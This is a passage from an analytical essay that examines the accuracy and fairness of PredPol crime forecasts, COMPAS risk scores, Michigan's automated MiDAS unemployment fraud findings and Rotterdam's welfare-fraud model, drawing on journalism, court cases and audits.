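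Journalists at The Markup found forecasts for 38 police departments on an unsecured server linked from the Los Angeles police website, and asked all 38 departments for patrol records. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports that only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a few days' worth. The others said that they did not have the data or that it was not public.

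Plainfield's records showed so few police visits to the forecast boxes that the journalists at first assumed the records were incomplete. Police officials then told them that the department had bought the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols, and that any visits were coincidences. Plainfield's data were therefore well suited to testing the forecasts, but they could not be used to test whether acting on the forecasts reduces crime.

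The Markup published the results in 2023 in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*. Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, PredPol made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield, each naming a type of crime, a box on the map and a police shift of just over 11 hours. The journalists dropped the 129 predictions that coincided with a police visit, leaving 23,631. They counted a prediction as correct if someone reported that type of crime in that box during that shift. They enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

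Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. For robbery and aggravated assault, which the software treated as one category, the rate was 0.6% (32 of 5,722). For burglary it was 0.1%. Including the 129 visited boxes that had been excluded made no significant difference.

The company did not respond to The Markup's findings. Its website had carried praise from a Plainfield sergeant, who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol PredPol boxes and that one robbery had happened 10 feet from a predicted location. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told The Markup he was not familiar with the incident and did not know how the sergeant had reached that conclusion.

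### How bad is 0.5%?

The low success rate is mostly due to the large number of predictions. Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the types PredPol was forecasting. If every one had fallen in exactly one matching box, the success rate would still have been just 1.4%. The founders' own trial also had low rates by this measure. In the silent tests, the algorithm correctly predicted between one and three crimes for every 100 boxes, even with several types of crime counted in each box.

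PredPol's accuracy is better judged against other ways of choosing boxes. The Markup concluded that it did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" but published no figures for random selection, which can be roughly estimated. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so a 600-foot box takes in about 1/465 of the city, and one shift is about 1/630 of the study period. Random boxes would therefore have produced about three correct predictions of robbery or assault, compared with PredPol's 32. For burglary, random boxes would have produced about four, while PredPol's predictions matched eight burglaries. The Markup's description is about right for burglary, although the numbers are too small to show much, but it is unfair for robbery and assault, where PredPol did roughly twelve times better than random selection.

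Beating random boxes is not much of an achievement, because crime is so concentrated that any list of a city's usual trouble spots would do it. In Maidstone, the seven-day map caught about fifty times as much crime as random boxes did. Police in Elgin, Illinois, had also been customers. Their chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought their own knowledge of crime patterns led them to similar predictions. When her department raised this, the company warned that the software might not be particularly effective in places with little crime.

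The Markup did not run an ordinary hot-spot map on the Plainfield data, so its analysis cannot show whether PredPol, for which the city paid $20,500 in the first year, provided anything a free map would not have. The Markup has published its code and data, so someone else should be able to make the comparison fairly easily. Any such test would share a weakness with the forecasts because both rely on reported crime, and victims report fewer than half of crimes to the police.

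### Predictive maps against ordinary ones

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a field experiment in 2012 comparing predictive maps with ordinary hot-spot maps. They used their own model rather than PredPol's. It estimated the chance of at least one property crime in the next month for each 400-foot square, based on past crimes, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the season. Six districts were matched in pairs, and one district in each pair was randomly assigned to send overtime patrols to the squares with the highest predicted risk. The other district sent its overtime patrols to places where crimes had recently clustered.

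RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by the same three researchers who evaluated Chicago's list, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictive maps. As in Chicago, the null result has several possible explanations. The trial had only six districts, the monthly meetings meant to settle tactics never took place, and officers' hours on the programme fell by more than 60% over its course. In the first four months, when effort was high, property crime in two of the three districts with maps fell by 35% relative to their controls. Good predictions may have caused the fall, but those two districts also had dedicated patrols and closer supervision, so the researchers could not identify the cause.

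They also considered that the predictions may have added too little to what conventional maps already showed. The predicted hot spots changed so little that analysts needed to rerun the model only once a month. The predicted boxes in Los Angeles also moved slowly.

When forecast areas are small, even a well-run trial has difficulty showing whether patrolling them reduces crime, because so few crimes happen in each one. Ratcliffe (2020) found less property crime in Philadelphia where marked cars patrolled predicted areas, but the size of the areas limited the experiment's statistical power. The benefits of the very precise forecasts that some vendors advertise are therefore unusually hard to measure.

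PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and began to market its software more as a way to manage patrols. In 2022 it pitched three packages to police in San Ramon, California. Only the most expensive included automated daily guidance on where to patrol, and San Ramon bought the cheapest. By October 2023 Geolitica was planning to close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, had hired Geolitica's engineers and was taking over its customers and some of its intellectual property. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that SoundThinking had not bought the source code for the crime predictions and had not been interested in it.

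## COMPAS and the prediction of reoffending

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) rates people, whereas PredPol's forecasts rated places. Courts, jails and probation services use it to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it in 1998. By 2018 agencies had assessed more than a million people with it, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In outside tests, COMPAS ranked people by their risk of rearrest about as well as the company's own research had suggested, or slightly worse, but claims that went further were harder to support.

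### From 137 questions to a score out of ten

A full COMPAS assessment has 137 questions, which staff answer from official records, an interview and the person's own responses. The questions include whether the person's parents have ever been to jail or prison and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper on another risk tool. Most of the answers help staff choose services such as drug treatment and do not affect the risk scores.

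The software first combines related answers into subscales. It then adds up the subscales and two ages, each multiplied by a weight. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, take this formula for the violence score from the company's documentation:

violence score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × problems with work and education) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

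Noncompliance includes offending while on probation. The score for general reoffending replaces the subscales for violence and noncompliance with ones for criminal involvement and substance abuse. The software then compares the total with those of a reference group and converts it to a number from 1 to 10. A 10 means that the person ranks in about the top tenth of the reference group, whatever their probability of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

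Northpointe has published the list of inputs but not their weights or how the answers make up each subscale. Rudin and colleagues checked the published formula without this information. A person with no record before the current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age, so if the published formula is right, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line. In data from Broward County, Florida, they lay on a curve. The general score (before conversion to a number from 1 to 10) fell by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50. The documentation therefore seems to be wrong or incomplete, though only the company could confirm it.

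Secrecy also makes individual mistakes hard to correct. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the wrong entry on the form only afterwards, and could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the entry had affected his score.

### The company's study and the sheriff's

Northpointe's main published evidence was a 2009 study of 2,328 people by Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret, who had helped to develop the tool. High scorers reoffended at 5.6 times the rate of low scorers. The study also reported a concordance of 68%, meaning that COMPAS put 68% of pairs of people in the right order of risk. Concordance is closely related to the AUC but allows for differences in how long researchers followed each person. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* quotes the study's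 rule of thumb that AUCs of 0.70 or more "typically indicate satisfactory predictive accuracy" and those between 0.60 and 0.70 indicate low to moderate accuracy, which puts the 68% just short of satisfactory.

The Broward Sheriff's Office had been using COMPAS since May 2008 to score people soon after arrest and help judges decide whom to release before trial. Researchers at Florida State University could find no published study that validated the tool for this purpose, so they ran one for the sheriff. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) followed 5,575 people booked into the county jail in 2009 and released before trial. Among the 2,518 with a full year of follow-up, police rearrested 18.1% of those rated low risk, 38.4% of those rated medium and 61.0% of those rated high.

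Those counts imply an AUC of about 0.69, almost the same as the company's concordance figure, even though COMPAS was being used in a new county and for a purpose for which nobody had tested it. This is probably the best independent result the tool has had.

Blomberg and colleagues went on to say that COMPAS had "high levels of accuracy" for violence and missed court dates too. Their data give much less support for this. About one in ten people with high violence scores had a new arrest for a violent crime within a year, compared with roughly 2% of people with low scores. So the violence score did separate people by risk, but most of those it rated high had no such arrest. The score for missing court hardly worked at all. People who scored 10 missed court less often over the year (14.3%) than people who scored 3 (18.3%), and in 23 of 50 comparisons the rate did not rise with the score as it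 should have. (The report also puts the overall share who missed court within a year at 62%, although no score in its table has a rate above 21.4%. At least one of these must be wrong.)

COMPAS also overstated women's risk relative to men's. Over one year, 19.6% of women rated medium risk were rearrested, about the same as the 19.5% of men rated low risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it, so the county was partly responsible for this failure.

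### ProPublica's test

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, ran a second test in Broward County. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and kept those of the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then searched court records for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 randomly chosen cases and found errors in 3.75% of them.

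High scorers reoffended at 3.5 times the rate of low scorers, compared with 5.6 times in Northpointe's own study. Concordance was 63.6% using the three risk levels and 66.4% using the ten scores. ProPublica accepted that these results showed the score had predictive value, but noted that both concordance figures were below Northpointe's 0.70. Northpointe objected that the journalists got better results from a smaller sample with complete case records. ProPublica agreed that the larger sample showed lower accuracy and said it had used the most complete data its method allowed.

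The violence score again did worse. Only 20% of the people scored as likely to commit a violent crime did so within two years.

Most of the public argument was about race. ProPublica counted medium and high scores as a prediction of reoffending and compared the errors for Black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
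| Share of those flagged who reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders not flagged (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

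### Why both sides had the numbers right

Northpointe rejected the finding of bias "unequivocally". In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company argues that the journalists chose statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates of reoffending, and that COMPAS has predictive parity, meaning that a flag is about equally likely to be right for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's positive predictive values support this, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Earlier results from Blomberg and colleagues also support it. Police rearrested 62.7% of the high-risk Black defendants in that study and 58.5% of the high-risk white defendants within a year.

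Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica replied that Northpointe's user guide says supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores, and that counting only high scores widened the gap in false positives to about three to one.

Both kinds of equality sound like things a fair score should have, but when base rates differ a score generally cannot have both. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, shows why with one equation. If p is a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate, then

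FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a score had a PPV of 60% and missed 40% of reoffenders in both groups. The last two terms would then multiply to 0.4 for both, and only p/(1 − p) would differ. With Broward's base rates, the false positive rate would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so most of the gap would be expected from any imperfect score with equal PPVs. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by this measure.

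A judge looking at a high score wants to know how often people with such scores reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. But the gap in error rates does not show that COMPAS gives different scores to people who are equally likely to reoffend.

ProPublica also compared defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later behaviour, and found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. Rudin and colleagues think the comparison fails because it assumes a linear effect of age. ProPublica's published results show three age bands (under 25, over 45 and those in between), so the criticism is not quite right as stated. Still, the bands are wide, COMPAS scores drop quickly with age among young defendants, and age and race are correlated in these data, so some of the 45% could easily be an effect of age. When Rudin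 and colleagues modelled the COMPAS scores, adding race barely improved the fit.

The base rates may be unreliable because they measure rearrest, which depends on policing as well as on offending. Dressel and Farid, whose study comes next, note that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can have equal PPVs across groups and still overstate that group's risk of committing crimes.

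### Age and previous convictions

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) used the Broward data to compare COMPAS with two much simpler alternatives.

The first was a set of predictions by 400 people recruited online. Each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years. They were right about 62% of the time on average, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. When the researchers pooled the participants' answers for each description, accuracy rose to 67%.

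The second was a simple formula that used the seven facts the volunteers had seen. It was right 66.6% of the time, against 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* It did about as well with only age and the number of previous convictions. The formula rates young people with many previous convictions as high-risk, which Farid called "kind of obvious" in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

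In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant made two main objections. One was that COMPAS risk scores use six inputs, not the 137 the study had reported. The figure of 137 was misleading, but six is not much better, because several of the inputs are subscales. By Rudin and colleagues' count, the general score uses 26 questions as well as the two ages. As Dressel and Farid replied in an email reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the two-variable formula did as well as COMPAS regardless of how many inputs COMPAS uses.

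The company's other objection was that the formula was overfitted, because the researchers had probably built and tested it on the same people. A formula with two variables and thousands of cases has very little room to overfit, though the worry would be reasonable for a model with dozens of variables. The formula did have an advantage, since it was fitted to Broward County defendants, while COMPAS was in use elsewhere long before the county adopted it. A test in another state would have been fairer, but the formula's accuracy would have to drop a lot there to make COMPAS's extra questions look worthwhile for predicting rearrest.

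The company also presented the result as good news, because it added to the studies showing that COMPAS "achieves good predictability". Dressel and Farid had not denied that COMPAS predicts reoffending, and that ability does not justify paying for it when two facts from a court file predict reoffending equally well.

The finding about untrained people has held up less well. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues pointed out that the volunteers received only relevant facts, learned after every answer whether they were right, and could earn a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%. Judges have to sort through a lot of irrelevant material and rarely find out what happened. Holsinger and colleagues also noted that COMPAS outperformed the individual volunteers by a small but statistically significant margin. They had no ties to Northpointe, though several had spent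 much of their careers developing or studying risk tools.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested how feedback affects people's predictions. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, only some of whom learned the outcome after each case. On the original Broward task, their results nearly matched Dressel and Farid's. People given feedback were 64% accurate, people without it 62% and COMPAS 65%. But when predicting violent rearrest, COMPAS was 89% accurate, people with feedback 83% and people without it only 60%, mainly because those without it predicted violence far too often. People also did worse than the algorithms on two datasets from another risk tool. Scientific American reported that Dressel and Farid contested these results.

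Only 11% of the people in that dataset were rearrested for a violent offence, so predicting no violent rearrests at all would match COMPAS's 89% accuracy. Lin and colleagues' own simple model matched COMPAS on violent rearrest and beat it on rearrest in general, 68% to 65%. Statistical prediction probably does have an advantage over unaided judgement in realistic conditions, but these data don't show that COMPAS has an advantage over simpler statistical models.

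The original study by Dressel and Farid still matters in court because US rules of evidence let judges exclude expert testimony if jurors could work out the same things for themselves. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* reports that several commentators have cited the study to argue that risk tools are no more accurate than lay people.

### Security levels in a New Mexico jail

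The Metropolitan Detention Center in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses COMPAS to decide where to house people. Staff assess new arrivals within 72 hours and assign them to minimum, medium or maximum security. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) checked those levels against disciplinary records for 40,170 bookings between April 2021 and December 2024, excluding cases in which staff had overruled the tool.

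| Security level | Bookings | With any recorded misconduct | Average stay | Incidents per 1,000 people per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 16,356 | 9.9% | 22 days | 235 |
| Medium | 21,902 | 16.6% | 39 days | 240 |
| Maximum | 1,912 | 26.6% | 63 days | 276 |

The AUC was 0.585, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. If only maximum security counts as a flag, 26.6% of flagged bookings involved misconduct (the PPV), but only 8.8% of the bookings that involved misconduct were flagged. Counting medium security as well raises that share to 72% but lowers the PPV to 17.4%, compared with a misconduct rate of 14.4% across all bookings.

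Much of the apparent difference between the levels arises because people in maximum security stayed almost three times as long as people in minimum security, so they had longer to break a rule. Per day in jail, they had only 17% more incidents, and medium and minimum security had almost the same rate. Other methods show a clearer difference. Severson estimated that 49% of people in maximum security would have at least one incident within 90 days, compared with 40% in medium and 33% in minimum. Severson concluded that the results support keeping COMPAS as one part of the jail's classification system. That seems defensible for identifying the small maximum-security group, but rather generous for separating medium from minimum.

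Severson warns that using three levels instead of the full score probably lowers the measured AUC. The effect appears modest, since concordance in ProPublica's analysis fell by less than three points with three levels instead of ten scores. In Broward County, the three levels still gave an AUC of about 0.69.

A more important limit is that the New Mexico result concerns breaking jail rules, not reoffending. It is evidence against assuming that a tool that works for one outcome will work for another, but not against COMPAS as a predictor of rearrest. The records are also a proxy outcome, because officers choose what to write up, and the security level itself may change how people behave. The document is marked as a draft, and some of its figures disagree, including the totals for dismissed infractions (2,155 in the text and 9,236 in a table).

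The jail already had a 2020 validation study by Jackson and Mendoza, which Severson calls the Northpointe study. Both studies compare security levels with misconduct for each booking, but Severson dropped the earlier study's analysis of staff overrides and added several measures of accuracy, including the AUC, and a separate analysis of serious misconduct. Severson gives none of the 2020 results, so readers cannot tell from the new study whether the tool does worse now than it did in the vendor's test. Risk tools often predict less well in later outside tests, a pattern that pooled studies of violence-risk tools help measure.

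### What counts as a good AUC

Whether any of these results is "good" depends partly on which company document sets the threshold. The 2009 study treated 0.70 as the start of satisfactory accuracy. A 2016 paper by Dieterich and colleagues at Northpointe also rated values above 0.70 as "good", and in 2018 the company called 0.70 the "increasingly accepted" standard. But Severson cites a 2019 equivant document that rates anything above 0.64 as "good" and 0.55 to 0.63 as "fair".

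The company's lower threshold had precedents. In their 2013 review of US risk tools, Desmarais and Singh also called 0.55 to 0.63 "fair", and a 2005 scheme treats 0.64 as a medium effect and 0.71 as a large one. The choice of threshold matters for COMPAS because its results for rearrest tend to fall between the two. ProPublica's 66.4%, read as an AUC, would be "low to moderate" under the company's 2009 rule and "good" under its 2019 rule. The New Mexico jail's 0.585 would be below the "low to moderate" range under the 2009 rule and "fair" under the 2019 rule.

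## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency automated the whole decision, whereas COMPAS gives a judge a score to consider. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued tens of thousands of findings of benefit fraud, most of them without any staff review. Judges, and later the agency itself, rejected most of the findings they examined.

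MiDAS applied fixed rules and issued decisions. It did not produce risk scores, unlike the statistical systems in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, which estimated a person's probability of fraud. But the basic test for MiDAS, as for any fraud detector, is how many of the cases it flags are actually fraud.

### How a mismatch became fraud

The process usually began when a claimant and an employer disagreed. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping claimants, described it in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*. The system compared the two sides' answers and treated any discrepancy as possible fraud by the claimant, never by the employer.

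Many mismatches came from averaging wages. Benefits depend on weekly earnings, but employers often reported wages by the quarter, so the agency spread the total evenly across the weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, averaging would assign $500 to every week and make the person's truthful reports of no earnings look dishonest.

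MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a multiple-choice question and space for a statement. Gray said claimants had 10 days to reply. According to the appeals court opinion in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain answers led to a fraud finding. The Sugar Law Center's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well* identifies "I needed the money" as one risky answer.

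After each finding, the agency sent a notice, and the claimant had 30 days to protest before the decision became final. Many people missed the deadline because they never saw the notice. Kohl explains in *Automated Stategraft* that the system issued findings on claims dating back to 2007 and sent them to out-of-date addresses. The penalty was 400% of the benefits in question, the highest in the country. A person who had received $10,000 therefore owed $50,000 in repayment and penalties, before interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

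Even people who supplied correct information could receive a fraud finding. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a *Detroit Free Press* investigation, describes Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had correctly reported that he quit his job. The agency's representative conceded at a hearing in April 2014 that Kester had committed no fraud, and the judge blamed a glitch in MiDAS. Another man, Nathan Gazza, faxed in his form, but the fax went into a document store that MiDAS could not read.

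### Counting accusations as success

The agency soon declared MiDAS a great success. According to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the agency said the project had come in on time and under budget and was catching fraud that the old system had missed. The number of people suspected of fraud had risen fivefold. The agency also expected to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. A state technology department report described the system as designed to run efficiently and "without human intervention", according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*.

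*Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency modernizes claims and tax processing* summarizes a case study by Fast Enterprises, the software's vendor. It credits the system with 61% fewer error-filled filings from employers, 105% more "non-monetary determinations" (eligibility decisions that do not depend on past earnings) and an extra $9 million in federal funding.

The claims about speed and staffing may well have been true. But a rise in fraud findings doesn't show that the findings are right, because loosening any detector's rules enough will also produce more of them. The agency eventually reversed 70% of the MiDAS-era findings that it re-examined. If that rate held for all of them, then for every 100 findings under the old system, MiDAS made 500, of which 150 would stand. Assuming every old finding was correct, which nobody has shown, MiDAS would have caught 50% more fraud while making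 350 unsupported accusations.

Revenue was no better as a measure, because wrongful penalties added to the agency's penalty fund just as deserved ones did. By Charette's account, the fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) cites a legislative estimate of $102.5 million after four years.

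In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounted testimony from Clay Tierney, who led the modernisation, that he and a colleague, Stephen Geskey, had investigated an alleged tendency to treat all overpayments as fraud and "did not find that to be the case". Geskey testified that he had recommended against the decision trees behind the fraud findings, but that his advice went "unheeded". The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, said that apart from occasional minor problems the system "did what we thought it was to do".

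### Four checks and their denominators

The error rates that people quote for MiDAS range from 44% to 93%, mostly because they describe different sets of cases.

| Cases examined | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings that claimants appealed (audit of February 2016) | Administrative law judges | 8% affirmed |
| 22,427 automated findings (review finished in late 2016) | The agency | 93% reversed |
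| 40,195 automated findings, not appealed (August 2017) | The agency | 85% reversed |
| 22,589 findings with some staff involvement, not appealed (August 2017) | The agency | 44% reversed |

The first row comes from Michigan's Auditor General, whose office is outside the agency. The auditors counted judges' decisions and did not re-decide any cases. FOX 17 went too far in describing the other 92% of claimants as "presumed innocent", because those cases include findings that judges modified or sent back for another look. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* puts the share sent back at 22%. The judges also sided with the agency in only 21% of appeals unrelated to fraud, so part of the problem was that the agency's decisions in general did poorly on appeal.

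The Auditor General's second audit, in April 2016, dealt with procedure. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), the audit found that the agency needed to gather more information before determining fraud and to explain its accusations more clearly. The agency had accepted most of the February audit, and pointed out in its reply that nobody had breached the MiDAS servers.

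The 93% figure is often misattributed. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) credits it to the Auditor General, but the agency itself reviewed the 22,427 cases (FOX 17, 2016). Self-review is normally the weakest kind of audit, though this one is fairly convincing because the result was so embarrassing to the agency. Moffett-Massey, who had run the agency for most of the period in question, was still its director when the review ended.

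The 93% reversal rate covers only the first batch of 22,427 cases. If those cases were among the 40,195 that the agency later reported on, the reversal rate for the remaining automated findings was about 75%, which is still very high but suggests that the first batch was not typical. Kohl applies the 93% to all of the more than 60,000 findings, which would make about 58,000 of them wrong, but the agency's final count was 43,928.

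### What an overturned finding means

Appeals and re-reviews measure different things. An appeal tests whether the agency can prove fraud at a hearing, where the claimant may bring new evidence. Only people who knew about the finding, disputed it and filed in time reached a hearing. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports 4,955 cases resolved through appeals and 62,784 in which the person never appealed, so appeals covered about 7% of the total.

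That 7% could easily be misleading. People with good evidence are more likely to appeal, which would make the system look worse than it was. But people who had moved could miss both the questionnaire and the notice, and so receive a fraud finding by default and never contest it. Their cases appear only in the re-reviews. The similarity between the 92% of one group that judges failed to affirm and the 93% of another that the agency reversed is mostly a coincidence.

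A reversal on re-review did not always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. If so, MiDAS's record-matching often identified a real problem, but the system wrongly attributed it to fraud. Fraud requires intent, which the rules inferred from a claimant's failure to respond or from a multiple-choice answer.

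Partway through the second review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that staff had re-examined 14,454 findings made with some human involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had rested on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many did not. Some of those claimants may have lied about their earnings, but the agency had accused them without the evidence to show it.

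These reversals also suggest that the lack of human review, which is often blamed for MiDAS's errors, was not the only problem. An investigator who relied on averaged wages would have made the same mistake as the computer. Of the findings with staff involvement, 44% were reversed, compared with 85% of those without, although the cases that reached an investigator may have been different to begin with.

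None of the reviews covered people whom MiDAS had not flagged, so its sensitivity, the share of real fraud it caught, is unknown. The reviews give a rough positive predictive value, which is at most 15% for the automated findings that nobody appealed.

### Shutting it off

Moffett-Massey had the automated fraud decisions switched off in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. Judges had by then been flagging faulty cases for more than a year. In September a Labor Department official warned her that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. In November the department formally concluded that the practice had broken federal rules. In the vendor's account, quoted by Kohl, officials eventually said, "I guess maybe you should turn it off now." The vendor maintained that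 the system had worked as the state intended.

The first review produced the figure of at least 20,000 people falsely accused, which the Associated Press (2017) reported when Moffett-Massey lost her post. The later figure of 40,000 initially referred, in early 2017, to the number of people whose cases the agency was reviewing, whatever the outcome. Two years later, the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) stated that the agency had reversed findings against nearly 40,000 residents and refunded them $20.8 million. That number of people is plausible, since there were 43,928 reversed cases and some people had several. But the refunds probably went to far fewer of them, because many had never paid anything and the agency's progress report had found money owing in only 13% of reversals.

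For others, the damage also included foreclosures, repossessed cars and bankruptcies, as Carr describes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017). Legislators later cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%.

### The lawsuits

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a first federal lawsuit in February 2017. Under the terms in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency would match wages to particular weeks, send fraud notices by mail as well as email, and not collect money while an appeal was pending. Trained staff were already making all fraud decisions.

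A state class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, took much longer. An appeals court dismissed it in 2017 because the claimants had sued too late, although some had learned of the accusation only when their tax refunds were seized. The Michigan Supreme Court revived the case, and the agency settled for $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, nearly nine years after the suit began. About 3,000 people shared the money, an average of under $7,000 each.

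In *Cahoo*, the other main federal case, an appeals court ruled in 2023 that two supervisors had immunity because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. Claims against Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, the contractor that managed the project, were still pending then.

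### From MiDAS to MiUI

Michigan kept using MiDAS for another decade, with people making the fraud decisions. Gray, its critic, became the agency's director, and during the pandemic the agency removed fraud controls from the system to pay claims faster. Bridge Michigan cites an estimate that $8.5 billion of the roughly $40 billion in benefits then went to probably fraudulent claims. The surge in claims and new federal programmes make it hard to say how much of that the controls would have stopped. Still, an agency can reduce false accusations by not looking for fraud, so the number of accusations, high or low, is a poor measure of success.

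The state hired Deloitte, a consulting firm, to build a replacement system, MiUI, for $78 million. MiUI opened to employers for tax filing in December 2025 and took over completely on 9 November 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency wants MiUI to automate routine claims so that staff can spend more time on complicated ones. Federal guidance now bars states from issuing these decisions without human review. The agency promised "robust anti-fraud protections" in *Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system* (2025), but MiUI has been fully live for less than a month, too short for appeals or audits to test that promise.

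## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The Dutch cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam built statistical models to choose which welfare cases their staff should check. Staff then decided whether anything was wrong, unlike in Michigan, where the fraud findings were automated. Rotterdam used its model for about four years before outsiders examined it. Amsterdam tested its model on live applications before adopting it, and dropped it when the results were poor.

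### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and re-examines some of them each year. In 2017 it began using a machine-learning model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to choose many of the people it re-examined. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that later obtained the model, counted 315 inputs. They included age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' subjective notes, some about physical appearance.

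Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors left by the ones before it. Each tree sorted people with up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and gave them a value. The software added up the values and scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1. The city then ranked everyone and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores.

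Rotterdam's model predicted any breach of the rules, deliberate or not, so "fraud score" is a loose name for its output. The city's executive relied on that point in a letter to councillors, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), arguing that a re-examination was a routine interview rather than a fraud investigation and mostly turned up mistakes to correct. A trade union and a civil rights group, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), had already used the same point against the city, arguing that if the checks mostly find mistakes, the city should help people with their paperwork instead of ranking them. The checks could be harsher than the executive suggested. Lighthouse Reports found that some involved home visits, and that small errors had led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

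### Fifty per cent better than random

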